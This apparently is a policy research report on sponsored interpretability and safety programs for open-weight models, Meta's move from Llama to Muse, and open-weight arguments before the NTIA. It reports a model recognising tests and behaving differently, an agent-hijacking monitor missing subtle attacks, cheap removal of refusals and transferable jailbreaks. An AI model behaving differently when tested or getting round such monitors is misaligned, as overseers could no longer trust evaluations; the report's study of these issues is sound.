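By 2026, free interpretability tools had been available for Gemma for well over a year, and Google's *Inside the Gemmaverse* reports more than a billion downloads. Yet among papers that used only one model family, more than ten times as many used Qwen as Gemma. Free interpretability tools clearly do not determine model choice across AI research as a whole.

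*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing published since 2018. Meta's open models appeared in 15,126 of them, Alibaba's in 8,788, Mistral's in 5,359, Google's in 4,372 and DeepSeek's in 3,815. Meta's Llama probably comes first because these totals include the years before Alibaba's Qwen overtook it. In Dunivin's count, Llama's share of multi-family papers fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in 2026.

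Geography explains part of Qwen's rise. After adjusting for other factors, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of those with no observed link to China.

Size may also affect which models researchers choose. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters accounted for 44% of the open-model mentions for which Dong and colleagues knew the size. Llama and Qwen both come in those sizes, while the nearest Gemma 2 model has 9 billion parameters. A researcher comparing models of equal size might leave it out, even though it is hardly more difficult to run.

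Interpretability research is too small a field for these totals to show whether Gemma Scope changed it. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, while Dunivin found 45,125 papers using language models in the first half of 2026. An extra 100 papers on Gemma would have raised Gemma's share of those papers by about 0.2 percentage points, so Google could have transformed interpretability research without visibly changing that share.

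A better measure would be each model's share of interpretability and safety papers before and after each tool release. Nobody appears to have published such a count, and no causal estimate of the tools' effect exists. *Modelpedia* (2026) comes closest. It catalogues 1,026 findings about models from papers at ICLR, a machine learning conference, most often about the Llama, GPT and Mistral families. But most of the findings come from the 2025 conference, whose papers were submitted in autumn 2024, only about two months after the release of Gemma Scope.

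Even that count would be hard to interpret because the field is growing. *Topical Phase Transitions* reports that the number of mechanistic interpretability papers had grown 3.7-fold. Research on Llama could therefore keep increasing, though more slowly, even if Gemma Scope drew researchers away from it.

Paper counts also miss most of the work that contests produce. In August 2025, more than 600 teams submitted reports on gpt-oss-20b to OpenAI's contest in three weeks. In the first half of 2026, only 105 papers used gpt-oss as their sole model family. Those papers don't show whether the contest created lasting interest, because it is unknown how many researchers would have used gpt-oss without it.

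Cheaper research may bring in new people. Dong and colleagues measured how unevenly institutions used each type of model, with 0 meaning equal use and values near 1 meaning that a few institutions accounted for nearly all the use. Open models of every size started at 0.95 or higher. By 2026, the score had fallen to about 0.82 for models of up to 10 billion parameters, but only to 0.90 for those above 70 billion. Use of small models spread further, which fits the idea that cost keeps some institutions out. But the figures cover every use of a model, so they are not evidence that sponsored tools helped.

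### Suites for Llama and Qwen

In October 2024, less than three months after Google released Gemma Scope, a group led from Fudan University in Shanghai released a similar suite of tools for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes 256 tools, covering four places in each of the model's 32 layers at two widths. Meta was not among the institutions behind it. Like Google, the group wanted to save other researchers from having to train such tools themselves.

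Llama Scope shows that researchers can get free tools for a popular model without its developer's help, though someone else must fund them. This weakens the argument that a developer can draw researchers to its model simply by paying for tools.

Qwen was already the most widely used open model family in published research when Alibaba released its own tools for studying it, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), in May 2026. Qwen-Scope covers the residual stream at every layer of seven models. Outsiders have since added sparse autoencoders, trained on public text, for the chat versions of Qwen3, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes. These also cover the attention and MLP outputs, which Qwen-Scope does not.

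But some suites are better than others for a given purpose. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) ran the same experiment on multilingual text generation with three of them.

| Suite | Share of the activation reconstructed | Could the team interpret individual latents? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | 90–96% | Yes |
| Qwen-Scope | 45–73% | Not reliably, because of reconstruction errors |
| Llama Scope | 26–55% | No |

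The researchers included all three models, but the tools gave them usable results about individual latents only for Gemma. A better suite can therefore affect which findings researchers produce, even when they don't favour its model. The comparison is limited because the Gemma SAEs had at least twice as many latents as the others and the experiment used particular layers and tokens. In a separate study of medical triage, Qwen-Scope did better, with a reconstruction error of about 34% against 14% for Gemma Scope 2.

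Comparing models from the same family would rule out some of the other explanations. Qwen-Scope covers Qwen3 8B but not Qwen3 14B, which has the same developer and licence. Suppose interpretability studies of the 8B model rose from 10 a year to 30 after the release, while studies of the 14B model rose from 10 to 15. If both would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the tool would account for 15 of the 30 studies of the 8B model. However, some of those researchers might otherwise have studied the 14B model, and the difference could also arise partly because the 8B model is cheaper to run. Gemma allows a similar comparison, because Google made a suite for Gemma 3 but apparently not for Gemma 4.

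### Questions that come with the tools

A sponsor can also suggest what to study with its tools. When it released the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) hoped that researchers would study how models reason in steps and find ways to tackle hallucinations and jailbreaks. The Llama Scope paper (He et al.) followed the example of the Gemma Scope paper (Lieberum et al.) in proposing research directions for its tools. Google's choice of questions may therefore have influenced work on Llama, a competitor's model, though listing ideas for users is common.

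Alibaba's examples are more commercial. The *Qwen-Scope* paper shows how SAEs can find redundant benchmark questions, classify toxic text, generate safety training data and stop a model from switching languages or repeating itself. Some of these uses concern safety, but people who follow the examples will mostly help develop better models and are less likely to look for a danger that Alibaba missed.

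Outsiders have studied questions that the sponsors did not suggest. The medical study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), appeared in the same month as *Qwen-Scope* and used both companies' tools to investigate whether the multiple-choice format causes apparent failures when models judge how urgently patients need care. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), by another team, used Gemma Scope 2 to check whether the published labels for latents remain accurate across languages, scripts and rewordings. The team chose the standard public tools in order to audit what practitioners use. Together with the earlier studies in which SAEs performed worse than simpler methods, this is good evidence that people still criticise tools they get for free.

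Researchers can also concentrate on one model without any sponsored tools. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers on the syntactic abilities of language models. BERT, which Google released in 2018, accounts for 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants. The review attributes this mainly to BERT's early availability, strong performance and usefulness for many questions. If interpretability researchers turn out to favour Gemma, its size and early adoption could also explain some of that preference.

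The same review found that most research concerned formal features of grammar, such as parts of speech and agreement, which are relatively easy to study with existing software, especially in English. Much less research examined how grammar and meaning interact. Convenient tools seem to have narrowed the range of questions researchers studied, even though no company was trying to promote a model.

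However, researchers can abandon a convenient method. After an influential critique of probing in 2022, the number of probing studies of BERT-like models in the review fell from 27 that year to 11 in 2023. Research on the whole topic was also declining, so the critique may not be the only cause. Still, the drop suggests researchers will not necessarily keep using SAEs just because somebody has already paid for them.

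### Sponsorship in AI, medicine and food research

Research on corporate funding is a rough guide to what sponsored programs might do. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Industry-funded papers had more influence on later work, and they increasingly cited one another and cited fewer papers without such funding. Companies may simply have funded stronger researchers, and the data end before Gemma Scope or Purple Llama existed. But if sponsored programs followed the same pattern, it would help the questions a sponsor favours spread to researchers it doesn't fund.

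Evidence on sponsorship is much stronger in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

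Standard checks for flawed methods did not explain the difference, but the choice of comparison might. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials tested a drug against a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Even an honest, well-run trial of this kind would not show that a competitor's drug works better.

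*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports a similar pattern in more recent trials. Of those funded only by industry, 92.1% favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 80.1% of those with mixed funding. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies might also be better at choosing treatments that work.

These results apply better to grants than to free tools. A drug company may help design a trial and analyse its data, whereas researchers can use Gemma Scope without involving Google. We therefore can't assume that free tools bias AI findings by 27%.

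Food research is a closer comparison because it concerns the choice of topic. The same health review describes a study of projects sponsored by the food industry, which found that 40% concerned lack of physical activity and 10% concerned highly processed food. Even if each project were sound, the collection as a whole would still direct attention away from the sponsors' products. The percentages alone don't prove that the companies caused the imbalance, since researchers without industry money might also prefer to study exercise.

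### Influence that funding statements miss

Researchers disagree about whether companies skew academic agendas, even in health research, where the problem has been studied for longer. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* identifies two weaknesses in earlier work. Much of it relied on asking researchers, who may not notice outside influences on their own choices. It also looked for direct links to companies, such as funding, so it could miss influence on researchers without such links.

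A company could reach such researchers through teaching. ARENA, a training course for people entering AI safety research, used models from the first Gemma Scope in its exercises, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* said the material would move to the new suite. Students who learn on these tools can start a project on Gemma without spending weeks learning another system. In the invented budget, choosing the competitor's model would also require those weeks. If a former student later publishes a study of Gemma, they will have no reason to mention Google in the funding statement.

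ARENA was already teaching with Google's tools, so the switch did not take students away from another developer. It did keep the exercises on Gemma when the older suite became dated. Nobody appears to have published figures on which models ARENA's students go on to study.

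## What happens to a program when the developer changes strategy?

Free tools can keep researchers working on one model for years, but the company that made the tools may switch to other models sooner. In April 2026 Meta introduced a new model family, Muse, and for four months it published no Muse weights. Purple Llama had released most of its tools alongside new Llama models, so with the change the program lost the model releases that had set its schedule.

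### From Llama to Muse

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and critics alleged that its training data contained answers to benchmark questions. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer, according to *Life After Llama*. A new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*. Outsiders could not download the model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes a "clean break" from Llama, though Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that the new model family would include open models.

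In an interview released on 13 May, Wang called Muse Spark "not suitable for open sourcing". Meta first released a smaller related model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August under the Apache 2.0 licence. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, and Meta made it by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. On 15 October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2 of Muse Spark.

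Meta still keeps its best models closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that the more advanced Muse Wonder will stay proprietary. Wang said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Version 1.3 of Muse Spark came out six weeks before Muse Spark Open, and Meta would not say whether it would publish those weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. The two versions perform very differently on one test of long coding tasks, where Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* reports scores of 75.4 for version 1.3 and 55.0 for version 1.2, so a flaw that outsiders find in the open version may not exist in the one Meta now sells.

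### Purple Llama since Llama 4

Meta released Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025, after releasing several other classifiers in the previous 16 months. It appears to have released no new ones in the year and a half since.

Work on CyberSecEval, the project's cybersecurity test, continued for longer. Exceeds AI, a service that summarises programmers' work, describes one contributor's changes between August 2025 and February 2026. In September the contributor added the tests of malware analysis and threat intelligence. In October they corrected how the software averaged insecure-code rates when a user tested several models, and in November they improved how it read models' answers. The January and February changes were security updates to other software the project relies on, and some tidying. This record of one person's work doesn't show what others were doing.

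In a copy saved in spring 2026, Meta's list of its Llama code repositories on GitHub dates Purple Llama's latest change to 18 March. It shows 22 open issues (problems or requests reported by users) and 21 open pull requests (proposed changes to the code). That combined backlog of 43 is up from five in early 2025, as counted by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects.

Either less attention from Meta or more users would explain that growth. Some requests also went unanswered long before Muse existed. An older list, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / facebookresearch/PurpleLlama issues and pull requests*, shows two requests for the scripts Meta used to evaluate Llama Guard still open after at least nine months.

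Meta has not announced an end to Purple Llama. In June 2026 the project's repository was still open to changes, while Meta had archived the Llama 3 and Code Llama repositories as read-only. The developer page for Muse Spark 1.3 also links to the old safety tools, now called Llama Protections. But in May 2026 Meta's *Llama Protections* page did not mention Muse, and its newest benchmark was CyberSecEval 4. Meta does not appear to have adapted any of the suite's classifiers or benchmarks for the Muse models. It publishes Muse code through a separate GitHub account, so a successor to Purple Llama could appear there under another name.

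At least one of the project's developers now works on Muse. Cyrus Nikolaidis, who helped create Prompt Guard 2 and LlamaFirewall, joined Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 and worked there on the system that monitors Muse Spark in use and on new content safety tests. One move is weak evidence about the whole team, but it illustrates how a company can keep investing in safety while outsiders receive less of the result, because nobody outside Meta can download the monitoring system for a closed model.

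Meta also tested Muse Spark on hacking benchmarks such as CyBench and CyberGym, according to its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026. The report's scorecards include a score for "secure code generation" without identifying the test, so Meta may still use part of CyberSecEval. The company also used PropensityBench, which measures how often a model chooses a dangerous tool under pressure, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. Using outsiders' tests reduces the conflict of interest that came with CyberSecEval, though not always by much. The university built PropensityBench with Scale AI, and Meta owns nearly half of Scale AI.

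### What came with each open release

| | Llama 4, April 2025 | Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Muse Spark Open, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Meta's Llama licence | Apache 2.0 | Meta's Muse licence, with some commercial limits |
| New safety classifiers | Llama Guard 4, Prompt Guard 2 | None named | None announced |
| New safety benchmark | CyberSecEval 4 | None named | None announced |
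| Program for outside organisations | Llama Defenders, which shares security tools with selected companies | None named | None announced |

Both Muse releases came with a lot of engineering help. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains how to run Glimmer on a laptop and fine-tune it on a single 80-gigabyte processor. For Muse Spark Open, Meta supplied faster code for running the model and support for further training. Safety researchers can also use this software, for example to test how easily someone could train away a model's refusals.

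Most of what Meta disclosed about Glimmer's safety is in its model card, which the user arpecious reproduces on the page for a derived model, *Optime-30B*. Meta did not count Glimmer as a frontier model under its own risk framework, but assessed it anyway. On six tests of biological and chemical knowledge, Glimmer scored below Kimi K3, a larger open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Meta concluded that Glimmer was "unlikely to materially enable new threats". For hacking and loss of control, Meta inferred that the risk was moderate or lower because Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark. That inference is reasonable for a distilled model, but the comparison with Kimi K3 has the same weakness as Meta's earlier reasoning about Llama 3 and phishing, since both use other companies' releases as the standard.

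Meta also recommends "additional guardrails" in the card. It says it tested Glimmer with "those safeguards" that filter prompts and replies, but doesn't name them in the card. They might have been Llama Guard 4 or something internal. Without Purple Llama, a deployer who wants the protection Meta tested cannot tell what to install.

Meta did publish some unflattering scores for Glimmer. On a test of how well models protect private information, Glimmer scored 26.4 for violations, compared with 12.1 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. On a test of agents, prompt injection attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time against Glimmer and 25.6% of the time against Gemma.

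### The evidence behind Muse Spark Open

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) covers safety in three short paragraphs. Meta reports that it gave the model additional safety training because of the risks specific to open weights, and that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's internal framework. The announcement does not describe a program for outside testers or say whether anyone outside Meta tested the model before release. It leaves detailed results to a model card and a full evaluation report, which Meta promised "soon". Because the announcement is a four-minute summary, this omission is weak evidence that no outside testing took place.

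Meta's case for releasing the closed Muse Spark relied partly on protections that open weights lack. According to the April report, the model probably reached "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before Meta added safeguards. Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" by making the model refuse dangerous requests, detecting people who persistently tried to misuse it, and monitoring behaviour over long periods. For version 1.1, Meta also could not rule out high risk in hacking before safeguards, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*.

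Muse Spark Open is the version after that. Meta's detection and monitoring don't cover private copies, so the remaining safeguard is the model's refusals, which fine-tuning can weaken. Meta may have reversed Wang's judgement of five months earlier because it had removed dangerous knowledge from the model, made its refusals unusually hard to train away, or decided that the remaining risk was acceptable given what other open models can do. The most useful evidence would be test results after a determined attempt to remove the refusals, like those OpenAI published for gpt-oss.

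Outsiders tested the closed versions by arrangement with Meta. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. Meta's follow-up found that this affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities. An external red team found a handful of jailbreaks, most of which Meta fixed in its own app before launch. The security company Irregular concluded in *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) that the model did not materially change the threat from hackers. These findings apply only partly to Muse Spark Open, which is a later version with different safety training and whose weights may not include the fixes made in Meta's app.

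Independent researchers can now repeat such tests without an invitation, but the model's size makes this expensive. If each parameter takes one byte, the weights alone need 816 gigabytes of memory, or at least eleven 80-gigabyte processors. At the $4 an hour assumed earlier for one processor:

Hourly cost: 11 × $4 = $44

Time that a $10,000 award would buy: $10,000 ÷ $44 ≈ 227 hours, or about nine and a half days

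The same award would cover 104 days of running a model that fits on one processor. As an alternative, Meta suggests two Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Several companies also host Muse Spark Open, so outsiders can test its answers cheaply, but they generally need to run their own copy to read its activations. Sponsored computing would therefore be more useful to researchers for this model than it was for Gemma 3 or gpt-oss, but the announcement does not include any.

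### What lasts without the sponsor

Published weights stay available because other people keep copies. For example, Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* offers a converted version of Meta's model that runs on other software. The classifiers stay available in the same way, and NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* still documents Llama Guard 4 for NVIDIA's customers.

How much outsiders can do with an old tool depends on its licence. According to SourcePulse's *PurpleLlama by meta-llama*, Meta released the benchmarks and Code Shield under the MIT licence, which lets anyone change and republish them with almost no conditions. Llama Guard and Prompt Guard have Llama licences, so anyone who builds an improved version must accept Meta's terms.

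Published data can also remain usable after the sponsor loses interest. Inspect Evals takes its CyberSecEval data from one fixed version of Meta's repository, so later changes by Meta cannot alter the test. Its maintainers produced their results on 11 April 2026, three days after Meta introduced Muse Spark. The test still depends on Meta leaving the files online or somebody having saved them. Part of the threat intelligence test may also need the original reports, which users have to obtain separately.

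Maintenance is harder to preserve. The averaging error of October 2025 was in a test that had been public for almost two years, and more such errors probably remain. Outsiders can correct them in their own copies, but only Meta can accept a correction into the official version. If it stops, two laboratories could report "CyberSecEval 4" scores that come from different code. Users also lose the people who can explain the reasons for a rule or label, and the money for new tests when models gain new abilities.

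A program can continue after the developer's priorities change. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 after it had deprioritized research on sparse autoencoders. Outsiders were still testing Llama Guard and using CyberSecEval in 2026, which suggests that their interest did not depend on regular new releases from Meta.

### How an unchanged tool loses value

AlignmentCheck, the part of LlamaFirewall that looks for hijacked AI agents, uses Llama 4 Maverick as a judge, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*. Maverick compares the agent's reasoning, tool calls and output with the user's original request.

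Suppose this judge catches 90% of obvious hijackings and 30% of subtle ones. In 2025, 60 of every 100 successful hijackings are obvious. By late 2026, the agents have become better at ignoring obvious attacks, so only 20 of every 100 successful hijackings are obvious.

Caught in 2025: 90% of 60 + 30% of 40 = 54 + 12 = 66

Caught in 2026: 90% of 20 + 30% of 80 = 18 + 24 = 42

The judge is as good as it was, but it now misses most of the hijackings that get past the agent. The user may still be safer overall, because fewer attacks get past the agent. But someone who relies on the 2025 figure of 66% will expect far too much from AlignmentCheck.

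Because LlamaFirewall's code is public, a user could replace Maverick with a newer model. The published accuracy would no longer apply, and the misses and false alarms would have to be measured again. Meta can do that work once for everyone while it maintains the tool, but if it stops, each user has to do it separately or use the tool without knowing its error rates.

Some tools depend more on a particular model than others. Prompt Guard 2 reads only incoming text, so it can protect a Muse model as easily as a Llama model, although attackers can test attacks on their own copy of it. Gemma Scope is tied to specific models, so a researcher who moves to a new generation of Gemma usually needs a new set of sparse autoencoders.

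## What do these programs prove in arguments over open-weight policy?

Companies also point to their programs when governments consider restricting open weights. In February 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for public comments on the risks and benefits of releasing powerful models' weights, for a report with recommendations that President Biden had ordered. The agency received 332 comments, including one from Meta that used a safety program in its policy argument.

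### What Meta told the agency

In its March filing, Meta (2024) asked the NTIA to recommend as few restrictions on open models as possible. It cited several of its own programs, a public red-teaming event, and some outside research in support.

| What Meta cited | What Meta used it to argue |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Filters make products built on Llama safer |
| CyberSecEval | Meta finds and reduces hacking risks before release |
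| DEF CON 2023, where over 2,500 hackers attacked several companies' models | Meta invests heavily in red teaming |
| Llama Impact Grants, with over 800 applicants | Llama has many socially useful applications |
| Outside research on BlenderBot 2, an older Meta chatbot | Openness helps people find and fix flaws |

Only the BlenderBot research illustrates the many-eyes argument. Researchers found ways to trick BlenderBot 2 into remembering misinformation, and Meta says it made BlenderBot 3 more resistant to this. Meta did not credit a sponsored program with the finding. Meta mentioned Purple Llama mainly as a sign that it releases models responsibly.

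Meta also said that developers had submitted dozens of bug reports, improvements and feature requests since the release of Llama 2, and that these had led to changes in its next models and to better tools such as Purple Llama. If so, outside scrutiny helped shape the program, though Meta did not say how many of the submissions concerned safety.

The DEF CON event is weak evidence for openness because hackers there also attacked models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not released the weights of their leading models. The event also contradicts Meta's statement in the same filing that closed models "must rely on in-house experts" to find their flaws.

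Critics sometimes suspect that companies use safety programs to advertise responsibility, and Meta's use of CyberSecEval is a fair example. In a filing, Meta called CyberSecEval the most extensive cybersecurity benchmark to date and said it had helped make Code Llama one of the safest coding assistants available. Meta left out the poor results it had published three months earlier for a group of models that included Code Llama. Officials who read only the filing would not have learned how Meta's models had done on the test.

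Meta also argued that it was too early for governments to require particular benchmarks, because researchers did not yet agree on how to measure the risks and any required test would soon be out of date. Project Zero found serious problems with the second version of CyberSecEval within about two months, which supports this argument. But if benchmarks were that immature, a company's results on them were not strong evidence of safety either.

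Elsewhere in the filing, Meta compared AI with ordinary software and credited the open-source community with finding and fixing the flaws Heartbleed, Shellshock, Spectre and Meltdown. Spectre and Meltdown were faults in commercial processors whose designs are secret, so they are poor evidence that publishing a design helps people find its flaws. Meta conceded an important difference, that a developer cannot patch a model after releasing it. It also knew of no way to regain control of released weights that would withstand a determined and well-funded opponent.

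### Zuckerberg's arguments in 2024 and 2026

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in a public letter in July 2024. Time reported that he thought open source would keep a small number of companies from controlling AI. In a passage quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, he added that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check bad actors. He also expected open systems to cause less accidental harm because many people could examine them, and he mentioned Llama Guard as a further protection.

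A year later, Zuckerberg was more cautious. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, reported that he cited risks from superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities.

On 10 August 2026, the day Meta released Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg published an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. It relies much more on the argument about power. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in about 6,500 words. In one of Zuckerberg's examples, the only person with a superintelligent lawyer could win in court without deserving to, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he worries more about centralisation than about any specific risk others raise.

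Zuckerberg writes less about scrutiny in the essay. He argues that open-source systems have proved more secure because more people can find their weaknesses and users can easily upgrade. He also predicts that once billions of people are using and scrutinising personal AI agents, developers will have worked out how to make them serve their users' interests. That prediction is about everyday use, so it would apply equally to a closed agent. He does not mention Purple Llama or any other sponsored program.

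The two arguments need different evidence. If openness makes models safer through scrutiny, outsiders should be finding serious flaws and someone should be fixing them. If its main benefit is that it keeps anyone from having too much power, even a model that nobody has examined could provide that benefit, and the results of a red-teaming contest would matter very little. A company that relies on the second argument therefore can't use its safety programs as the main evidence for it.

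The argument about power also does not address some safety problems. Platformer objected that Zuckerberg had redefined AI safety as a question of who holds power, when the more worrying question is whether people can control the systems at all. Giving everyone a copy of the same model does not remove its flaws. Different models might check one another, as Zuckerberg hopes, but only if their flaws differ.

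When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it made a claim closer to the argument from scrutiny. Meta described open releases as "part of how safety work advances across the field". Studies of other companies' open models support a modest version of this. Outsiders used Gemma to learn where sparse autoencoders fail, for example, and used gpt-oss-20b to explain a weakness that also affected a closed model. But research that helps the field does not show that a particular model is safe to release. For that, Meta relied on its own safety training, evaluations and release thresholds, and cited no outside program or finding. (In his August essay, Zuckerberg had said that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them.)

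### What the NTIA decided

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time", but monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. In a fact sheet dated 30 July, NTIA (2024) limited this advice to currently available systems. Google released Gemma Scope the next day and OpenAI announced its contest a year later, so of these three programs, the agency could have considered only Purple Llama.

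The agency broadly accepted the many-eyes argument. It wrote that open weights let more people look for vulnerabilities, and that most useful testing requires access to the weights, though access is not enough for exhaustive testing. In discussing these benefits, NTIA cited academic research on subjects such as watermarking and interpretability, along with an auditing tools project from the nonprofit Mozilla, but not Purple Llama. It used Meta's filing for other points, such as how to compare the risks of open models with those of closed models and older technology.

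The agency still did not conclude that scrutiny outweighed the risks. It listed as an open question whether open weights advance safety research more than they add risks of misuse or loss of control. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. Its decision to leave open weights unrestricted thus rested mostly on uncertainty, and there is little sign that the record of any company's program influenced it.

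The NTIA also noted that most research on a model's abilities begins after its release, so evidence that would have justified restricting the model may arrive too late. Contests and free tools have the same limitation. Entrants in OpenAI's contest began work on the day the company released gpt-oss-20b, so their findings could inform decisions only about later models. The outside reviewers of OpenAI's retraining study worked before the release, but their task was to check the study's method.

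In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg proposes that companies give the government copies of new models partway through training. Officials could then look for dangers while the weights were still private. But he proposes this mainly so that the government can strengthen critical computer systems in advance, and he wants to avoid delaying releases.

The NTIA's 2024 decision should not be treated as approval for the models of 2026, because the risk of misuse it weighed has changed a great deal. The agency believed then that no model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could already get from the internet. By April 2026, Meta had concluded that, before safeguards, its closed model Muse Spark probably reached "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons. The NTIA's judgement needs repeating with current evidence.

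### From a program to a case for release

A company might argue that governments should permit its open-weight releases because it sponsors outside scrutiny. The program justifies a release only if six things are true.

| Step | What the evidence shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A program exists | Google, Meta, OpenAI and others have run several | A commitment to continue for as long as people use the model |
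| Outsiders take part | More than 600 teams entered OpenAI's contest, and many researchers used Gemma Scope | How much of this work people would have done anyway |
| They find serious flaws | Contest teams found new weaknesses in gpt-oss-20b, while most users of other programs found faults in tools and tests | A reliable measure of how much harm the flaws could cause |
| Someone repairs the flaws | Google improved Gemma Scope, and the Allen Institute for AI corrected a model card | A public list of repairs that OpenAI made after its contest |
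| The repairs reach users | Companies can replace a safety filter without changing the model | Figures on how many do so, or on how many move to a newer model |
| The gain exceeds the added misuse | OpenAI estimated what attackers could get from a retrained gpt-oss | An estimate of the harm that outside scrutiny prevented |

The evidence is good for the first two steps, fairly good for the third, and much thinner after that. This matters because the steps depend on one another. Suppose a contest uncovers 40 serious flaws in a model that many companies use. The developer fixes 20 of them in its next version, and 30% of the companies switch to that version within a year.

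Share of flaws repaired: 20 / 40 = 50%

Average reduction in exposure to the flaws: 50% × 30% = 15%

The contest would look very successful, but 85% of the exposure would remain. A closed-model developer that made the same 20 repairs could give them to every customer at once, reducing exposure by 50%.

Even the 15% applies only to people who want the repairs. In its comment to the NTIA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) distinguished harms that the people running a model do not want from harms they cause deliberately. A hospital whose chatbot gives bad advice will want a safer version, but a criminal who uses the same model to write malware will keep the old one. CISA expected responsibly developed open models to be less prone to harm overall than models the public cannot audit, but that argument is much stronger for accidents than for deliberate misuse.

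Opponents of open release have the better evidence on deliberate misuse. The NTIA cited research in which removing the safety training from Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model cost less than $200 and left its performance intact. A contest that makes a model's refusals more reliable does little to stop someone who can remove them for that price.

Open release also makes it harder to catch attackers. OpenAI told the NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It could not have done so if the hackers had been running their own copies. The following year OpenAI released gpt-oss, which it cannot monitor in this way. The NTIA noted that the hackers had used closed models, which suggests that withholding weights does not keep attackers away.

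Scrutiny can add to the risk, because an attack that researchers develop on an open model may work on others. The NTIA cited a method for jailbreaking Llama 2 that also worked on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The developers of those closed models can respond to a published attack, but people running old copies of Llama 2 may never do so. A fair assessment would have to include both this risk and the benefits of such research cited in the many-eyes argument.

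Nobody appears to have made such an assessment for a sponsored program. OpenAI's retraining study comes closest on misuse, but it measured what the model could do in tests, and the resulting harm would also depend on how many people tried to misuse it and what else they needed. For benefits, contest organisers count entries and awards, which are little evidence of how many people avoided harm because someone found a flaw.

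### Programs for closed models

A company can also sponsor outside scrutiny without releasing weights, as OpenAI did with its bounty for GPT-5. This makes it easy to credit openness with benefits that come from the money. Suppose outsiders would find the following numbers of serious flaws in the same model over a year:

| | Without a program | With a program |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 10 | 30 |
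| Open-weight model | 25 | 50 |

Outsiders might, for example, find 10 flaws in a closed model with no program, 30 in a closed model with a sponsored program, and 50 if the company also released the weights. A company that released the weights and sponsored the program could truthfully say that outsiders found 40 more flaws than if it had done neither. But the program alone would have led to 20 of those, so a government deciding whether to allow the release should consider only the other 20.

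No one has published real figures of this kind, and they would be hard to collect because a company cannot both release a model's weights and keep them closed. The studies suggest where open weights make the most difference. Outsiders need the weights to read a model's activations, as one team in OpenAI's contest did. They also need the weights, or generous access from the developer, to test how easily someone can train away a model's refusals. For ordinary jailbreaks, a closed model with a well-funded bounty may attract just as much useful testing.

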